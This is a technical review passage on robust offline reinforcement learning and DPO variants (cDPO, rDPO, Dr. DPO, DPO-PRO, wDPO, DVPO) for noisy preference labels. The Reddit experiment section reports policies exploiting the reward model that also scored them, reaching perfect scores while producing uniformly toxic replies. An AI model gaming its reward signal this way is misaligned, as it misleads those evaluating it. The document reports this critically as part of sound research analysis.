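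They also compared ILQL with plain CQL applied token by token. In this test, the policy asks questions about a hidden image. It loses one point for every turn before another model can identify the image, and two points whenever the other speaker answers yes or no. All the models started from the smallest GPT-2.

| Method | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.57 | 0.46 |
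| Single-step value learning | −5.91 | 0.35 |
| Decision transformer | −6.70 | 1.15 |
| CQL | −7.32 | 1.98 |
| Fine-tuning on the best dialogues | −7.48 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on all dialogues | −10.85 | – |

Plain CQL scored only slightly higher than fine-tuning on the best dialogues, and its score was the most sensitive to the choice of settings. CHAI, a version of CQL that treats whole utterances as actions, matched ILQL when well tuned but was less stable and took more than twice as long to generate text. The rewards followed fixed rules, so these scores measure how well each method learns, not how well it copes with noise.

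Snell and colleagues did use noisy human judgements in another experiment, on 4 million Reddit comments. A reply earned 10 points if readers voted it up on balance and 0 if they voted it down. A separate model, trained to predict these votes, scored the results. ILQL reached 9.83 out of 10 when trained on the real votes, compared with 6.23 for single-step value learning and 7.06 for fine-tuning on upvoted comments only. When the vote-predicting model also supplied the training rewards, both ILQL and single-step learning reached 10.0.

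Reddit votes are noisy, but ILQL clearly learned from them, most likely because it averages the outcomes of many similar comments, as a mean-based method would. The experiment doesn't show that pessimism helped, because it has no run with clean votes and no run without CQL's penalty.

The perfect scores also need cautious interpretation, because the same model supplied both the rewards and the final scores in those runs. Toxicity ratings suggest that the policies had found a narrow way to score well with that model. On a scale of 0, −5 and −10, both ILQL policies trained for upvotes averaged exactly −5.00 with no measurable variation, so practically every reply counted as moderately toxic. The model fine-tuned on all comments averaged −3.51.

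None of these studies trains a language model with plain CQL on noisy preference labels. CQL's formula makes it plausible that the method is too conservative for such data, but this claim is based on reasoning and results from other tasks.

### Corrupted data and milder caution

The closest evidence on how pessimism performs on bad data comes from robot control. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) mention careless and malicious RLHF annotators as a motivation, but they tested simulated robots. They added random noise, at a scale of one standard deviation, to the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the recorded steps.

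EDAC and MSG, two leading pessimistic methods, lost a lot of performance when the data was corrupted. Both use ensembles of Q-functions to lower the values of untried actions, so they resemble CQL and taking the minimum over heads. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which ILQL builds on, was robust to corrupted states, actions and rewards but not to corrupted next states. Plain imitation lost only 0.4% on average, partly because it ignores rewards, which also limits how well it can perform.

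Yang and colleagues attribute IQL's resilience mainly to how it trains its policy. The policy imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with a high advantage, so an inflated Q-value can give a recorded action too much weight but cannot steer the policy towards an action that nobody took. They also prove a bound in which the error due to corruption is proportional to $\sqrt{\zeta/N}$, where $\zeta$ is the total amount of corruption and $N$ the number of records. This error vanishes with more data only if the corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. The share of wrong preference labels usually stays roughly constant as a dataset grows, so $\zeta/N$ does too, and collecting more labels from the same source doesn't remove the error.

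IQL also uses the lower of two Q-function estimates. Yang and colleagues found that this helps by penalising corrupted data but becomes unstable when the next states are wrong. Their improved version, Robust IQL, replaces the minimum with a quantile of a larger ensemble. For example, with five independent, normally distributed estimates, the second-lowest is on average 0.50 standard deviations too low, compared with 1.16 for the lowest. Robust IQL also uses the Huber loss, which grows in proportion to large errors instead of their squares, so a few extreme targets cannot dominate the fit.

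Other researchers have tried to make CQL itself less pessimistic, including in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Cal-QL* (2023), which is aimed at policies that continue training online after learning from a fixed dataset. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, keep the conservative penalty but replace the one-step Bellman update with one that uses several recorded steps. The resulting values stay closer to those of the policy that produced the data, which reduces the need for pessimism about untried actions. They report that the method gives less pessimistic estimates, guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that produced the data, and clearly outperforms one-step methods on D4RL, the benchmark of control tasks that includes the Hopper datasets.

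Staying close to the recorded behaviour is safer when the data comes from a competent policy and the rewards are accurate. When preference labels are biased, a longer run of recorded steps includes more of the recorded rewards, including the wrong ones. Each of these remedies makes CQL penalise rare replies less, but a common reply that annotators overrate would keep its inflated value.

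## Direct preference optimisation against the worst plausible labels

Because DPO trains the policy directly on labelled pairs, a developer who distrusts the labels has to change the loss. The simplest changes assume a known share of labels is flipped. Distributionally robust methods minimise the highest loss over a set of distributions close to the recorded data. Other methods try to identify the wrong labels.

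### One flipped label

The DPO loss depends on a pair only through its margin $m$, which is $\beta$ times the gap between the log-ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the chosen and the rejected response. The margin measures how far training has moved the policy towards the chosen response. The loss is

$$\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m) = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

and each update raises $m$ with a push of $\sigma(-m)$. The push is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. It never reaches zero, so no finite margin minimises the loss.

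If the label is backwards, $m$ measures movement towards the worse response, and the loss keeps falling as the policy makes the better response less likely relative to the worse one. More labels on the same pair would limit this. If 80% of them favoured one response, the average gradient with respect to the margin would be zero at a margin of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$. But many datasets have only one label per pair, so only what the policy learns from similar pairs limits the movement.

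With a larger $\beta$, the policy moves less for a given margin, but the loss still has no minimum. This may be why a stronger KL penalty gave so little protection in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. IPO, a method related to DPO, limits the movement by replacing the loss with the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a target of $1/(2\beta)$, so a flipped pair stops moving the policy once the gap reaches the target.

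### The ten-point warning

Gao and colleagues warned that a ten-point increase in noise can lower the win rate by thirty points. Their 2024 experiment used a T5 policy with 770 million parameters, on Reddit summaries and helpful dialogue. The policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A T5 reward model with 11 billion parameters supplied the correct labels and later judged the results. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels and trained the policy with DPO.

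Even at 45% noise, the trained policy beat its starting point on more than half of the prompts. It fell below half only at 50%, where the labels are random. The effect of random flips on the gradient suggests why the steep losses came only above 40% noise. At the start of training every margin is zero, and flips at a rate $\eta$ shrink the average gradient to $1-2\eta$ of its clean size. Going from 20% to 30% noise reduces this fraction by a third, from 0.6 to 0.4, while going from 40% to 50% reduces it from 0.2 to zero.

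Gao and colleagues also tried removing pairs whose two responses had similar quality scores. This helped when the noise came from judges who struggled to compare similar responses, even at a threshold that removed more than half of the data. It didn't help with random label flips, which are just as common among easy pairs. The quality scores came from the reward model that supplied the correct labels, so the benefit should be smaller with a less accurate scorer.

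### Smoothing the labels or correcting the loss

Suppose labels flip at a known rate $\varepsilon$. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, treats every label as right with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\ell_{\text{cDPO}}(m) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

This is label smoothing. Robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the second term and rescales the result:

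$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}}(m) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The rDPO loss, averaged over correct and flipped labels, equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Backward correction likewise makes GRPO's rewards equal, on average, to the rewards without label noise.

The table compares the three losses when the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 2 and 20% of labels are flipped. The last row gives the average push on that margin, where a positive number means the loss strengthens the correct ranking.

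| | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the label is right | 0.127 | 0.527 | −0.540 |
| Loss if the label is flipped | 2.127 | 1.727 | 2.794 |
| Average loss | 0.527 | 0.767 | 0.127 |
| Average push | −0.081 | −0.201 | +0.119 |

With only correct labels, DPO would have a loss of 0.127 and a push of 0.119, and rDPO recovers both. Plain DPO lowers the margin because its average optimum under the noisy labels is a preference of only 80%, or a margin of 1.39. cDPO lowers it further, to an average optimum of 68%, or a margin of 0.75, because it smooths labels that are already noisy.

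The benefit of cDPO is that it limits how far any one pair can move the policy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares the push each method applies to a pair's margin $m$. This push is $\sigma(-m)-\varepsilon$ for cDPO and $\sigma(-m)+\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ for rDPO. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, cDPO's push reverses once the margin passes 1.39, so a policy that memorises a flipped label stops at that margin. rDPO's push never falls below one third, and its loss on a single pair has no lower bound. rDPO corrects for flipped labels on average, but a policy that memorises individual pairs will move further on the flipped ones than it would under DPO.

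Experiments don't show a reliable winner. The table gives win rates from three studies, by Xu and colleagues, Cao and colleagues, and Liu, Ma and colleagues (*wDPO*, 2026). The opponents and judges differ between studies, so win rates can be compared only within a row.

| Study and model | Added noise | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Pythia 2.8B | 30% random flips | 41.82 | 42.72 | 42.96 |
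| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | None | 69.19 | 59.48 | 82.13 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 40% flips that depend on content | 64.35 | 67.05 | 57.80 |
| Xu and colleagues, Pythia 1B, HH Golden | 40% flips that depend on content | 26.85 | 49.05 | 54.10 |
| Cao and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | None | 42.9 | 42.6 | 35.4 |

Both corrections assume random flips, but in the one row with random flips they gained only about a point. In the second row, which had no added noise, rDPO beat DPO by 13 points and cDPO trailed DPO by 10. Of the three losses, rDPO also pushes the model hardest and cDPO least, so the result may have more to do with the strength of training than with noise. The win rates from Xu and colleagues are erratic too. DPO's win rate on UltraFeedback rose from 56.35% at 20% noise to 64.70% at 30%, while its accuracy in ranking test pairs fell.

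### The worst case over a whole dataset

cDPO and rDPO need a flip rate. Distributionally robust DPO needs only a bound on how far the data might be from the truth:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}[\ell]$$

The uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution of prompts, responses and labels within a distance $\rho$ of the dataset. The inner maximisation finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the policy on it. At $\rho = 0$ the method is plain DPO. As $\rho$ grows, the worst distribution concentrates on fewer pairs, until all its weight is on the pair with the highest loss.

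Dr. DPO, one of the best-known versions, uses the KL divergence as its distance. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

$$\beta' \log \mathbb{E}\big[\exp(\ell/\beta')\big]$$

where a large $\beta'$ gives the mean loss and a $\beta'$ close to zero gives the maximum.

Because this form guards against the highest loss, it can make a wrong label more influential. Suppose four correctly labelled pairs each have a loss of 0.127 and one flipped pair has a loss of 2.127. At $\beta' = 1$, the flipped pair gets 65% of the total weight, compared with 20% in an ordinary average. Reversing the signs, to give $-\beta'\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(-\ell/\beta')]$, reduces the flipped pair's share to 3%, but the method is then closer to a best-case rule.

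The reversed form would better explain how well Dr. DPO does with flipped labels. When Liu and colleagues tested it with 30% of labels flipped, Dr. DPO won 52.93% of comparisons, ten points more than rDPO.

Kim and colleagues argue that earlier robust versions of DPO are too conservative because they guard against changes in the prompts and responses as well as the labels. Training may then focus on very unlikely prompts and improve the policy more slowly on the data it sees. A distribution at a finite KL divergence from the dataset, however, can only reweight recorded examples, so a KL-based set excludes new prompts. It also excludes the possibility that a pair's label is wrong if the dataset contains only one label for that pair. Versions based on the Wasserstein or total variation distance don't have this restriction.

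### Doubting only the preference probability

Kim and colleagues propose DPO-PRO, which takes the prompts and responses as given and treats only the preference probability as uncertain. They reason that developers control where prompts and responses come from, and that uncertainty about them shrinks with more data. More labels, however, do not remove subjectivity or a judge's errors.

For each pair, DPO-PRO needs an estimate $q$ of the probability that a judge prefers the first response. This could be the share of annotators who chose it, a language model's average verdict over repeated queries, or a probability computed from reward scores. The uncertainty set contains every probability $p$ with

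$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)} \le \rho$$

The worst case is whichever end of this range contradicts the policy. If the policy favours the first response, it is

$$\hat p = \max\Big(0,\ q - \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\Big)$$

For $q = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.1$, this gives 0.56. The formula replaces the inner maximisation, so the method costs almost nothing extra.

Substituting $\hat p$ into the loss yields ordinary DPO plus a penalty. Let $m$ now be the margin of the first response over the second. Since $\ell(-m)-\ell(m) = m$, the loss is

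$$q\,\ell(m) + (1-q)\,\ell(-m) + \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$$

as long as $\hat p$ stays between 0 and 1. Kim and colleagues interpret the last term as a penalty on overconfidence. It grows with the margin in either direction, carries the most weight when judges are evenly split, and vanishes when they are unanimous.

A penalty proportional to $|m|$ also sets small margins to exactly zero. If $\hat p$ is above one half, the best margin satisfies $\sigma(m) = \hat p$. If subtracting the square root lowers $q$ from above one half to below it, the best margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair. The table shows the result for $\rho = 0.1$.

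| Judges who prefer the first response | Best margin without the penalty | Best margin with it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.22 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.00 |
| 100% | No limit | No limit |

At $\rho = 0.1$, the ideal policy ignores every pair with $q$ between 0.35 and 0.65. The range is 0.41 to 0.59 at $\rho = 0.03$ and 0.46 to 0.54 at $\rho = 0.008$. With a larger set, the policy ignores more real but modest preferences, which is over-conservative when the estimates are accurate.

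Kim and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. They treated a reward model's probabilities as the truth, but trained on a mix of each probability $q^*$ and its complement, $(1-\alpha)q^* + \alpha(1-q^*)$. The table gives win rates against the dataset's chosen responses, as scored by a reward model.

| Method | No noise | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
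| DPO | 29.80% | 28.23% | 21.77% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40% | 29.14% | 21.36% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56% | 27.76% | 22.02% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31% | 27.70% | 23.21% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20% | 27.04% | 24.06% |

At $\alpha = 0.3$, all three DPO-PRO settings did worse than DPO and Dr. DPO on the reward-model measures, although according to the paper's text DPO-PRO beats both baselines on these measures at every noise level. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, DPO-PRO also did worse than both baselines without noise and at $\alpha = 0.3$.

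DPO-PRO with $\rho = 0.1$ was ahead at $\alpha = 0.6$, but there the noise has reversed the majority preference on every pair. All the training probabilities lie between 0.4 and 0.6, inside the range that DPO-PRO ignores at this setting, so the ideal policy is the reference model. DPO-PRO did better because it learned almost nothing, while DPO learned the reversed preferences. At $\alpha = 0.3$, DPO-PRO with the same $\rho$ ignores every pair on which fewer than about 88% of judges agreed before the noise was added, which may explain why it did worst.

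The second experiment concerned a maternal health programme in India that can make only a few live calls each week. Llama 3 8B wrote reward functions to decide which mothers should get calls, and GPT-4o mini judged the outcomes. Without noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. At $\alpha = 0.3$ the order reversed, with 45.0% for DPO, 54.8% for Dr. DPO and 63.9% for DPO-PRO. Noise should not raise a method's win rate by almost 29 points, so something other than robustness probably affected these results.

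A more basic limitation of DPO-PRO is that it reduces exactly to DPO when a pair has a single yes-or-no label, because $q$ is then 0 or 1 and the penalty disappears. A flipped label then does as much damage as it would in DPO. Kim and colleagues suggest smoothing such labels first, which amounts to cDPO with an added penalty. The set is also narrowest when a judge is most consistent. If a language model prefers the longer answer in 95% of repeated queries, DPO-PRO treats that preference as reliable, even if it reflects a bias towards length.

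### Responses with few comparisons

The width of DPO-PRO's set depends on how evenly judges split, not on how many comparisons support the estimate. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, address the second problem. They place an interval of radius $\kappa(y)$ around each response's estimated reward $\hat r(y)$ and optimise for the bottom of the interval. The best policy is then

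$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(y)-\kappa(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the ordinary DPO solution multiplied by $\exp(-\kappa(y)/\beta)$ and rescaled, so a developer can apply this adjustment to a trained model without retraining. With $\beta = 0.1$, an extra 0.1 of uncertainty cuts a response's odds by 63%. Uncertainty that is the same for every response cancels out in the rescaling.

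The radius comes from a graph whose points are responses and whose links are comparisons. If annotators compared A with B 100 times and B with C only 4 times, the radius for C is about 1.9 times as large as the radii for A and B.

The theoretical case for pessimism takes only a few steps. Assume that every interval contains the true reward $r$, and ignore the KL penalty. Let $y^*$ be the truly best response and $\hat y$ the one with the highest $\hat r-\kappa$. Then

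$$r(\hat y) \ \ge\ \hat r(\hat y)-\kappa(\hat y) \ \ge\ \hat r(y^*)-\kappa(y^*) \ \ge\ r(y^*)-2\kappa(y^*)$$

The chosen response is therefore worse than the best one by at most twice the uncertainty about the best one, no matter how poorly the data covers the others. A method that picks the highest $\hat r$ can fall short by $\kappa(y^*)+\kappa(\hat y)$, which includes the uncertainty about the response it picks. This second term can be large, because responses with few comparisons more often get very high estimates by luck.

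The guarantee is weak if the best response is itself rare, which is the situation in which CQL rejected the better reply.

The method also depends heavily on the labels. Ahmed and colleagues prove that their intervals contain the true rewards with high probability if the rewards are bounded, the comparisons link all the responses, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. They cite earlier theory of learning from comparisons, including *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) by Banghua Zhu, Michael Jordan and Jiantao Jiao.

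Wrong labels break the last assumption. If the true gap between two responses is 3 and 20% of labels are flipped, the estimated gap approaches 1.22 as comparisons accumulate, while the radius shrinks to zero. The intervals eventually exclude the true rewards, although the ranking is still right. If annotators favour longer responses, the ranking can be wrong too, and more comparisons narrow the intervals without correcting it.

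Another problem is that the usual dataset contains only one pair per prompt. Both responses then have the same radius, so the penalty cancels between them. Responses outside the pair have no comparisons, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The experiments are small. In a simulated grid with risky and safe actions, robust DPO earned a return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and broke constraints 73% less often. For Qwen2.5 0.5B on the Anthropic data, Ahmed and colleagues reweighted the outputs by how ambiguous each comparison was. Preference accuracy stayed at 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 48% to 67%. The gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected responses grew from 21.97 to 23.05 at the strongest setting, which they count as a success. But pessimism should normally make a model less confident, which would narrow the gap.

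### Estimating which labels are wrong

Other methods use the policy's own ranking as evidence about each label. Liang and colleagues show that under DPO, a high loss is an unreliable sign that a label is wrong. Suppose 30% of labels are flipped and, for each of two pairs, 60% of judges would choose the right answer. DPO is guaranteed to give the correctly labelled pair a lower loss than the flipped one only if its predicted probabilities are within four percentage points of their final values. A model in the middle of training is unlikely to be that close.

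ROPO changes the loss so that a preference pair has less effect on the policy when the policy strongly favours the response labelled as worse. It alternates between training with this loss and discarding the pairs with the highest losses. On three datasets, with up to 40% of labels artificially flipped, the win rate fell by at most 4%.

RE-PO, from Cao and colleagues, and FA-DPO, from Xu and colleagues, use probability models that are nearly identical. Let $p = \sigma(m)$ be the policy's probability for the labelled choice and $\varepsilon$ the chance that the label is wrong. The probability of seeing the label is $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, and the probability that it is correct is

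$$w = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p}{(1-\varepsilon)\,p+\varepsilon\,(1-p)}$$

Both methods then push the margin by $w-p$. RE-PO estimates one $\varepsilon$ per annotator from the average of $w$ over that annotator's labels. FA-DPO predicts a separate $\varepsilon$ for each pair from the responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and the margin. The table shows the effect at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

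| Policy's probability for the labelled choice | Confidence in the label | Push | DPO's push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 8% | 0.07 | 0.99 |

Cao and colleagues say that low confidence turns the update towards the opposite preference. In their practical algorithm, which recomputes $w$ at every step, this can happen only if $\varepsilon$ is above one half. Otherwise $w$ exceeds $p$, and the policy still moves slightly towards the suspect label.

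On AlpacaEval 2, which measures win rates with a language model as judge, RE-PO raised Mistral 7B's length-controlled score from 28.5% to 35.5% and Llama 3 8B's from 40.8% to 44.1%. These runs had no added label flips and treated all labels as coming from one annotator. Mistral reached 35.5% with an initial reliability of 0.9, but only about 31% with values of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99. The main results use the values that scored best on this same benchmark, which may exaggerate the gain.

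In a more realistic test on MultiPref, which has 227 identified human annotators, RE-PO raised the length-controlled score by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 points for Llama.

FA-DPO had much larger gains with artificial flips. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped according to content, Llama 3.1 8B trained with FA-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons, while DPO and cDPO tied for second at 56.1%. But a logistic model of each pair's features generated the flips, and FA-DPO fits a logistic model of such features. Real annotators' errors may not follow this pattern.

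An annotator who favours long answers is a particular problem for FA-DPO and RE-PO. FA-DPO's length features are the two responses' average length and the size of the difference between their lengths, which stay the same if the responses swap places. They can represent that long pairs are hard to judge, but not that the longer answer wins too often. RE-PO's single number per annotator can't represent this either. If the policy has already learned to favour length from these labels, both methods will treat the biased labels as more reliable than the ones that contradict them.

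wDPO, from Liu and colleagues, treats flipped labels and close calls separately. For likely flips, it uses the cDPO loss with a different smoothing weight for each pair. The weights go to the pairs with the most negative margins in each batch, and their average cannot exceed 0.3. This step starts only after 30% of training, because early margins are unreliable. The second step, named after the statistical practice of winsorising outliers, pulls losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way back to that level.

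The researchers tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF with preference labels flipped at random. Attack success is the share of test prompts to which Pythia 2.8B gave an answer that the MD-Judge model classified as unsafe.

| Method | Win rate, no flips | Win rate, 30% flips | Attack success, no flips | Attack success, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.23% | 41.82% | 57.14% | 69.05% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.41% | 52.93% | 17.04% | 31.95% |
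| wDPO | 59.92% | 55.14% | 13.03% | 22.06% |

wDPO did best throughout, but most of its lead over DPO was there before any flips. Its win rate then fell by 4.8 points, twice as much as DPO's, though DPO had little to lose, since the untrained model already scored 40.18%. On attack success, wDPO did hold up better than the other two.

When the researchers tried each step alone without adding label flips, limiting the largest losses helped more than correcting the labels. This is consistent with Yeh and Li's cleaning experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removing the disputed pairs worked far better than reversing their labels.

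## DVPO: a value model that treats good and bad outcomes differently

DVPO (distributional value modeling-based policy optimization) changes PPO's value model to predict a distribution of possible rewards at each token instead of a single number. Extra loss terms, called asymmetric risk regularisation, are meant to narrow the lower tail of that distribution while keeping the upper tail wide.

Zhu and colleagues published DVPO in December 2025 as an alternative to worst-case and mean-based methods. They argue that worst-case methods make training stable but discard the high values that a policy could learn from. They also argue that mean-based methods such as PPO and GRPO reduce variance but give the policy too little help on subjects it wasn't trained on. They aim to maximise expected reward while controlling risk.

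### Two hundred quantiles per token

DVPO's value model has a shared network and three output heads. At every token, each head estimates 200 quantiles, spaced half a percentage point apart. DVPO averages the heads at each level. If $\theta_{i,j}$ is head $i$'s estimate of quantile $j$, the combined estimate is

$$\theta_j = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\theta_{i,j}$$

Averaging reduces the errors that the heads make independently. If those errors are normally distributed, the average of three heads has 33% of a single head's variance, while the minimum has 56%. Neither the average nor the minimum can remove an error in the rewards themselves.

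How much information a distribution can add to a mean depends on the reward. In the dialogue tests, a reward model scored the responses. In the maths and science tests, the reward came from checking answers against majority-vote labels. If such a reward is always 0 or 1, the distribution at each token depends only on the chance of success. With a 70% chance, the lowest 30% of the 200 quantiles are 0 and the rest are 1. The chance of success is also the mean, so an accurate distribution holds no more information than an accurate mean. Any benefit from learning to predict the distribution would have to come from its effect on training, which might improve the shared network.

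### Advantages, quantile by quantile

DVPO computes advantages with generalised advantage estimation, the method that PPO uses, but applies it to each quantile separately:

$$A_{t,j} = r_t + \gamma\,\theta_{t+1,j} - \theta_{t,j} + \gamma\lambda\,A_{t+1,j}$$

The value model's new target for each quantile is $\theta'_{t,j} = \theta_{t,j} + A_{t,j}$. To update the policy, DVPO averages the 200 advantages into one number and uses it in PPO's clipped objective.

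The table works through a two-token response with three quantiles, a final reward of 1 and no discounting.

| | Low quantile | Middle quantile | High quantile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted value before token 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Predicted value before token 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Advantage of token 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Advantage of token 1 at λ = 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
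| Target before token 1 at λ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Target before token 1 at λ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target before token 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first token makes the outcome more predictable, so the low quantile rises by 0.3 and the high quantile falls by 0.1. A risk-sensitive policy could give the token extra credit for this, but DVPO averages the three advantages to 0.30, the same advantage PPO would compute from the average values of 0.50 and 0.60.

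### Fitting the quantiles

The core of the value model's loss is quantile regression, which estimates a quantile by penalising errors in the two directions unequally. For the 10% quantile, each unit by which the prediction is too high costs 0.9, and each unit by which it is too low costs 0.1. The two costs balance when a tenth of the outcomes lie below the prediction. For level $\tau_j = j/200$, with error $u_j = \theta'_j - \theta_j$, DVPO's version is

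$$\frac{1}{200}\sum_{j=1}^{200}\big|\tau_j - \mathbb{1}(u_j<0)\big|\,L_\delta(u_j)$$

$L_\delta$ is the Huber loss, and $\delta$ is the error size at which it switches from squared to proportional growth. It makes training smoother, but it means that the predictions are no longer exact quantiles. If rewards are 0 or 1 and $\delta = 1$, a common choice, every error falls in the squared part. For a success rate $p$, the estimate at level $\tau$ then settles at

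$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}$$

instead of jumping from 0 to 1. The average of these estimates isn't the success rate either.

| True success rate | Average of the predicted quantiles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.82 |

This effect follows from the formula, but Zhu and colleagues don't discuss it or give their value of $\delta$. Like random flips, it moves the predictions towards one half without changing their order. A smaller $\delta$ reduces the distortion.

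DVPO also compares each predicted quantile only with the target at the same level. QR-DQN, an earlier quantile method, compares each prediction with every target quantile, so it fits the combined distribution of outcomes. The difference can matter when a target depends on later predictions. For example, if a state has two equally likely continuations with success rates of 55% and 95%, its correct success rate is 75%. At $\lambda = 0$, matching level by level with exact quantile regression gives 55%, because each quantile below the median settles at the lower of the two continuations' quantiles. A larger $\lambda$ weakens this effect because the targets then depend more on the observed reward.

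### The other seven loss terms

DVPO adds seven terms to the core loss. The risk threshold of 0.1 puts 20 of the 200 quantiles in each tail.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Core quantile regression | Errors at every quantile | 1 |
| Risk weighting | The same errors, with more emphasis on low quantiles | 0.3 |
| Lower-tail calibration | A wrong average for the lowest 10% | 0.5 |
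| Upper-tail calibration | A wrong average for the highest 10% | 0.3 |
| Mean shift | A predicted mean below the target mean | 0.2 |
| Tail shape | A lower tail wider than the target's, or an upper tail narrower than the target's | 0.1 |
| Curvature | Certain patterns in the gaps between tail quantiles | 0.2 |
| Agreement between heads | Differences between the three heads' quantiles | 0.1 |

Risk weighting adds a second copy of the core loss, with a factor $w(\tau_j)$ that is larger for low quantiles. Zhu and colleagues give no formula for the factor. They expect it to make the updates more conservative, but multiplying a quantile's loss by a positive factor doesn't change the value that minimises it. A model that could fit each quantile freely would therefore make the same predictions with or without this term if no other terms affected the quantiles. In DVPO, the term can make a network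 with limited capacity fit low quantiles more closely, and it can reduce how far the other terms shift them.

The calibration terms compare tail averages. For the lower tail, the average of the worst 10% is CVaR at 10%, and the loss in the main text is

$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta'_j - \sum_{j=1}^{K}\theta_j\Big)^2, \qquad K = 20$$

The pseudocode divides by $K$ inside the square, which makes the lower-tail loss 20 times smaller. If every target is 0.1 above its prediction and the error lies in the squared part of the Huber loss, the core loss is 0.0025. The weighted lower-tail term adds 0.1 in the first version, or 40 times the core loss, and 0.005 in the pseudocode, or twice the core loss. *DFPO* (Zhu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to DVPO that also divides inside the square. The smaller version therefore seems more likely, but even that is more than a minor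 adjustment to the core loss.

The mean-shift term is

$$\max\big(0,\ \bar\theta' - \bar\theta\big)$$

where the bars denote averages over the 200 quantiles. The term is meant to prevent persistent underestimation. However, it applies to each sampled response separately, so it also penalises predictions that are right on average. For a prompt with a 50% success rate, a prediction of 0.5 is too low whenever the response succeeds and too high whenever it fails. The term pushes the prediction up after a success and never pushes it down after a failure. If the main loss were half the squared error, adding this term at a weight of 0.2 would move the best prediction from 0.5 to 0.6.

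The agreement term sums the squared differences between two heads over all the quantiles, then averages these sums over the three pairs of heads. It makes the heads' estimates more stable but reduces the benefit of having several heads, since averaging works best when their errors are independent.

### The one-way penalties on tail shape

The tail-shape term is the clearest expression of DVPO's asymmetry. With $V$ for the variance of the quantiles in a tail, it is

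$$\max\big(0,\ V_{\text{low}}^{\text{predicted}} - V_{\text{low}}^{\text{target}}\big) + \max\big(0,\ V_{\text{high}}^{\text{target}} - V_{\text{high}}^{\text{predicted}}\big)$$

The first part sets a maximum width for the lower tail, and the second sets a minimum width for the upper tail.

In an example with ten quantiles, DVPO's 10% tails would each contain only one quantile, and the variance of a single quantile is always zero. The example therefore uses three quantiles in each tail. The predictions and targets might be as follows.

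| | Lower tail | Middle | Upper tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.05, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 |
| Target | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 |

The lower tail has a variance of 0.0150 in the prediction and 0.0017 in the target. In the upper tail the two variances are swapped, so both penalties are 0.0133. In the lower tail, training moves 0.05 up and 0.35 down, towards their average of 0.20. In the upper tail, it moves 0.65 down and 0.75 up, away from their average of 0.70.

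Swapping the two rows would make the predicted lower tail too narrow and the predicted upper tail too wide. Both penalties would then be zero, so this term would not correct either error.

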